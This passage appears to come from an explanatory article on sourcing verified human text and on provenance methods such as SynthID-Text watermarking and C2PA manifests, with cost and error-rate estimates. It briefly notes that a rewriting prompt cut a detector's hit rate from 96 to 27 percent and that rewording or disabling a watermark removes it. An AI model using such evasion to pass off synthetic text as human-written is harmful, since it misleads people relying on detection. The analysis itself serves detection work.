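| Replace FineWeb-Edu | About 1 trillion words | $10 billion |

The first two rows use the rule of thumb that if none of n documents is falsely flagged, the true rate of false flags is probably below 3/n. The word-frequency estimate is optimistic because a writer who uses an unusual word once is likely to use it again, and repeats by one writer provide less information than uses by different people.

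Checking authorship adds to the cost. Keystroke records show when text was pasted, but a writer can retype an answer from a phone. Supervised writing in a room without devices is more reliable, though it limits who can take part and how long they can write. A detector is cheap, but a dishonest writer might get past it. Ren and colleagues developed a prompt for rewriting synthetic abstracts that reduced Pangram's detection rate from 96 to 27 percent.

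Screening the sample with a detector would also make some measurements circular. If a developer pays for 1,000 texts to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, then discards every text it flags, the measured false-positive rate will be zero whatever the true rate is. Checks on the writing process avoid this because they don't depend on what the text looks like.

Even honest paid writing differs from what people write unprompted. The buyer chooses the topic and length, and the writer has a reason to finish quickly and please the buyer. If the task is to describe a recent holiday, "beach" and "hotel" will be far too common for a word-frequency table. Asking for many kinds of text helps, but paid writers can't easily reproduce an angry product review or a message to an old friend. The people who accept such work may also differ from the wider population in age, education and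 first language.

The difference affects estimates of how much of the web is synthetic. Suppose a detector flags 25 percent of pages and has a sensitivity of 93 percent. With a false-positive rate of 4.5 percent, measured on old crawls, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a prevalence of 23 percent. If 1,000 new pages verified as human-written showed that the rate had risen to 7 percent, the estimate would fall to 21 percent, with a sampling margin of about 1.5 points. But a thousand paid essays wouldn't contain the page templates that seem to cause most false flags on the web, so their false-positive rate could be quite different. Researchers would need to recruit owners of ordinary websites who could document how they wrote their pages.

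### A watermark in the choice of words

A provenance mark records where content came from. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, puts the mark in the words as a watermark that readers don't notice but anyone with the secret key can detect.

At each step, the language model calculates the probability of every possible next word as usual. SynthID-Text uses the key and the preceding few words to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. In a simplified version, it then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities. If their numbers differ, it keeps the candidate with the 1. If they match, it picks one at random. The real system runs a knockout tournament with many candidates and assigns new numbers in every round.

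To check a text, the key holder recomputes the numbers and counts the ones. People don't know the key, so about half of their words have a 1. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the word after "The sky is" (0.5 for "blue", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.2 for "falling"), the two draws for a marked text produce the same word with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38, and that word has a 1 half the time. If the words differ, the chance that at least one has a 1 is three quarters. The chosen word therefore has a 1 with probability 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.75, or 65.5 percent.

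The small bias adds up. If the key holder flags any 200-word text with at least 122 ones, the results in this simplified version are approximately:

| Text of 200 words | Expected number of ones | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 100 | 0.1% |
| Marked | 131 | 92% |
| Marked, then half the words replaced | 116 | 19% |
| Marked, but one word has a 98% probability at each step | 102 | 0.3% |

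The last row shows why a watermark is weak in text that allows little choice of words, such as a standard legal clause. It is also weak in short texts. With an equally strict threshold, the key holder would catch only about a fifth of marked 50-word texts. Replacing words weakens the watermark more in practice than the third row suggests, because each number depends on the words before it.

Unlike every detector described so far, this one needs no sample of human writing. The way the key assigns the numbers determines the expected score of a human text, which stays at one half even if people start to write like chatbots. The method therefore avoids both a contaminated and an outdated reference, but it can recognise only text that somebody marked with a known key.

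### A signed history for a file

C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record to a file without changing its words. The record, called a manifest, can state which program created the file and what edits followed. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The program's maker or the publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody alters the file without signing a new manifest, the hash no longer matches. A program that supports the standard can add a manifest for each edit and link it to the previous one.

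A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true. A newspaper could sign an article without knowing that a freelancer had used a chatbot. A manifest also might not address authorship. IPTC, for example, looks for manifests in which publishers state whether others may use an image for training.

A C2PA manifest is also easy to lose, because someone who copies three paragraphs from a signed document into a blog leaves it behind. A watermark would survive the copying, but C2PA gives more detail when the whole file stays together. Most web pages contain text that people have pasted, typed or edited in a form, so C2PA seems better suited to photographs and finished documents than to ordinary web prose.

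### Why a missing mark proves little

Text with no detected watermark may come from a person, but it may also come from a model that adds no watermark or from a downloaded model whose user has switched the watermark off. Translation or rewording may have removed its watermark. The text may also carry a watermark whose key belongs to a company the developer hasn't consulted.

How much marks help depends on how many synthetic pages still have a detectable one. Suppose that a third of English pages are synthetic, as in August 2026, and that a developer removes every page with a mark:

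| Synthetic pages with a detectable mark | Synthetic share of the remaining pages |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

No one seems to have measured which row is closest to the truth for web text. Google said in May 2025 that its SynthID watermarks were in more than 10 billion pieces of content, but that total included images, audio and video as well as text, and counted what its systems had produced rather than what people had published. Voluntary standards can spread slowly, judging by other machine-readable signals. Of the roughly 500 publishers that IPTC checked, about half blocked at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, but only nine had the separate file for stating their rights over data mining under EU law.

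Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Under an amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, providers of systems already on the market by August 2 had until December 2 to comply. The August 2026 crawl is therefore too early to show the rule's effect.

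The Act will leave gaps even if every provider obeys it. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. A page that a person wrote and a model polished could therefore lawfully go unmarked, although Visokay and colleagues would count it as synthetic. The Act also requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, and it can't add them to pages that models wrote before 2026, which will stay in crawls for years.

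### Matching the source to the tool

The best source of human text depends on how much text a tool needs and how recent it has to be:

| Tool | Archive from before 2022 | New verified writing | Provenance marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency table | Clean, but lacks new words | Affordable for common words only | Remove some synthetic text from new sources |
| Supervised detector | Large training set, but outdated | Tests for false positives and provides some current examples | Identify marked text without training |
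| Perplexity filter | Clean model of older prose | Rarely worth the cost | Remove marked pages before ranking |
| Quality classifier | Human examples of good writing | Affordable for current examples | Remove marked pages before or after filtering |
| Human-likeness measure | Risk of memorised text and old topics | Good fit, because the sample is small | Screen new samples for marked text |
| Prevalence estimate | False-positive rate before 2022 | Current false-positive rate, if the sample consists of web pages | Give a minimum, not a total |

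An update of wordfreq could combine all three sources. Speer's data up to 2021 would provide the long list of rare words. A few million words of paid writing on varied topics could show which common words people now use more or less often. If "crucial" had doubled in frequency in recent web pages but hardly changed in the paid sample, the web figure would be suspect, though the paid writers' topics might explain part of the difference. Removing marked synthetic pages would make recent web text somewhat safer for counting new names, which the old data lack and the paid sample is too small to measure. Counts of the rarest new words would remain uncertain, because nobody could tell how many of their uses came from unmarked synthetic pages.

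A human-likeness test is much easier to repair, since about $15,000 would pay for the texts that MAUVE needs. A tester could have people write them under supervision and give the model the same tasks, so that the artificial setting would affect both sides of the comparison. The tester would also have to keep the texts private so that no later model trained on them. The result would apply only to those tasks, and the tester would have to buy a new sample every few years as people's writing changed.
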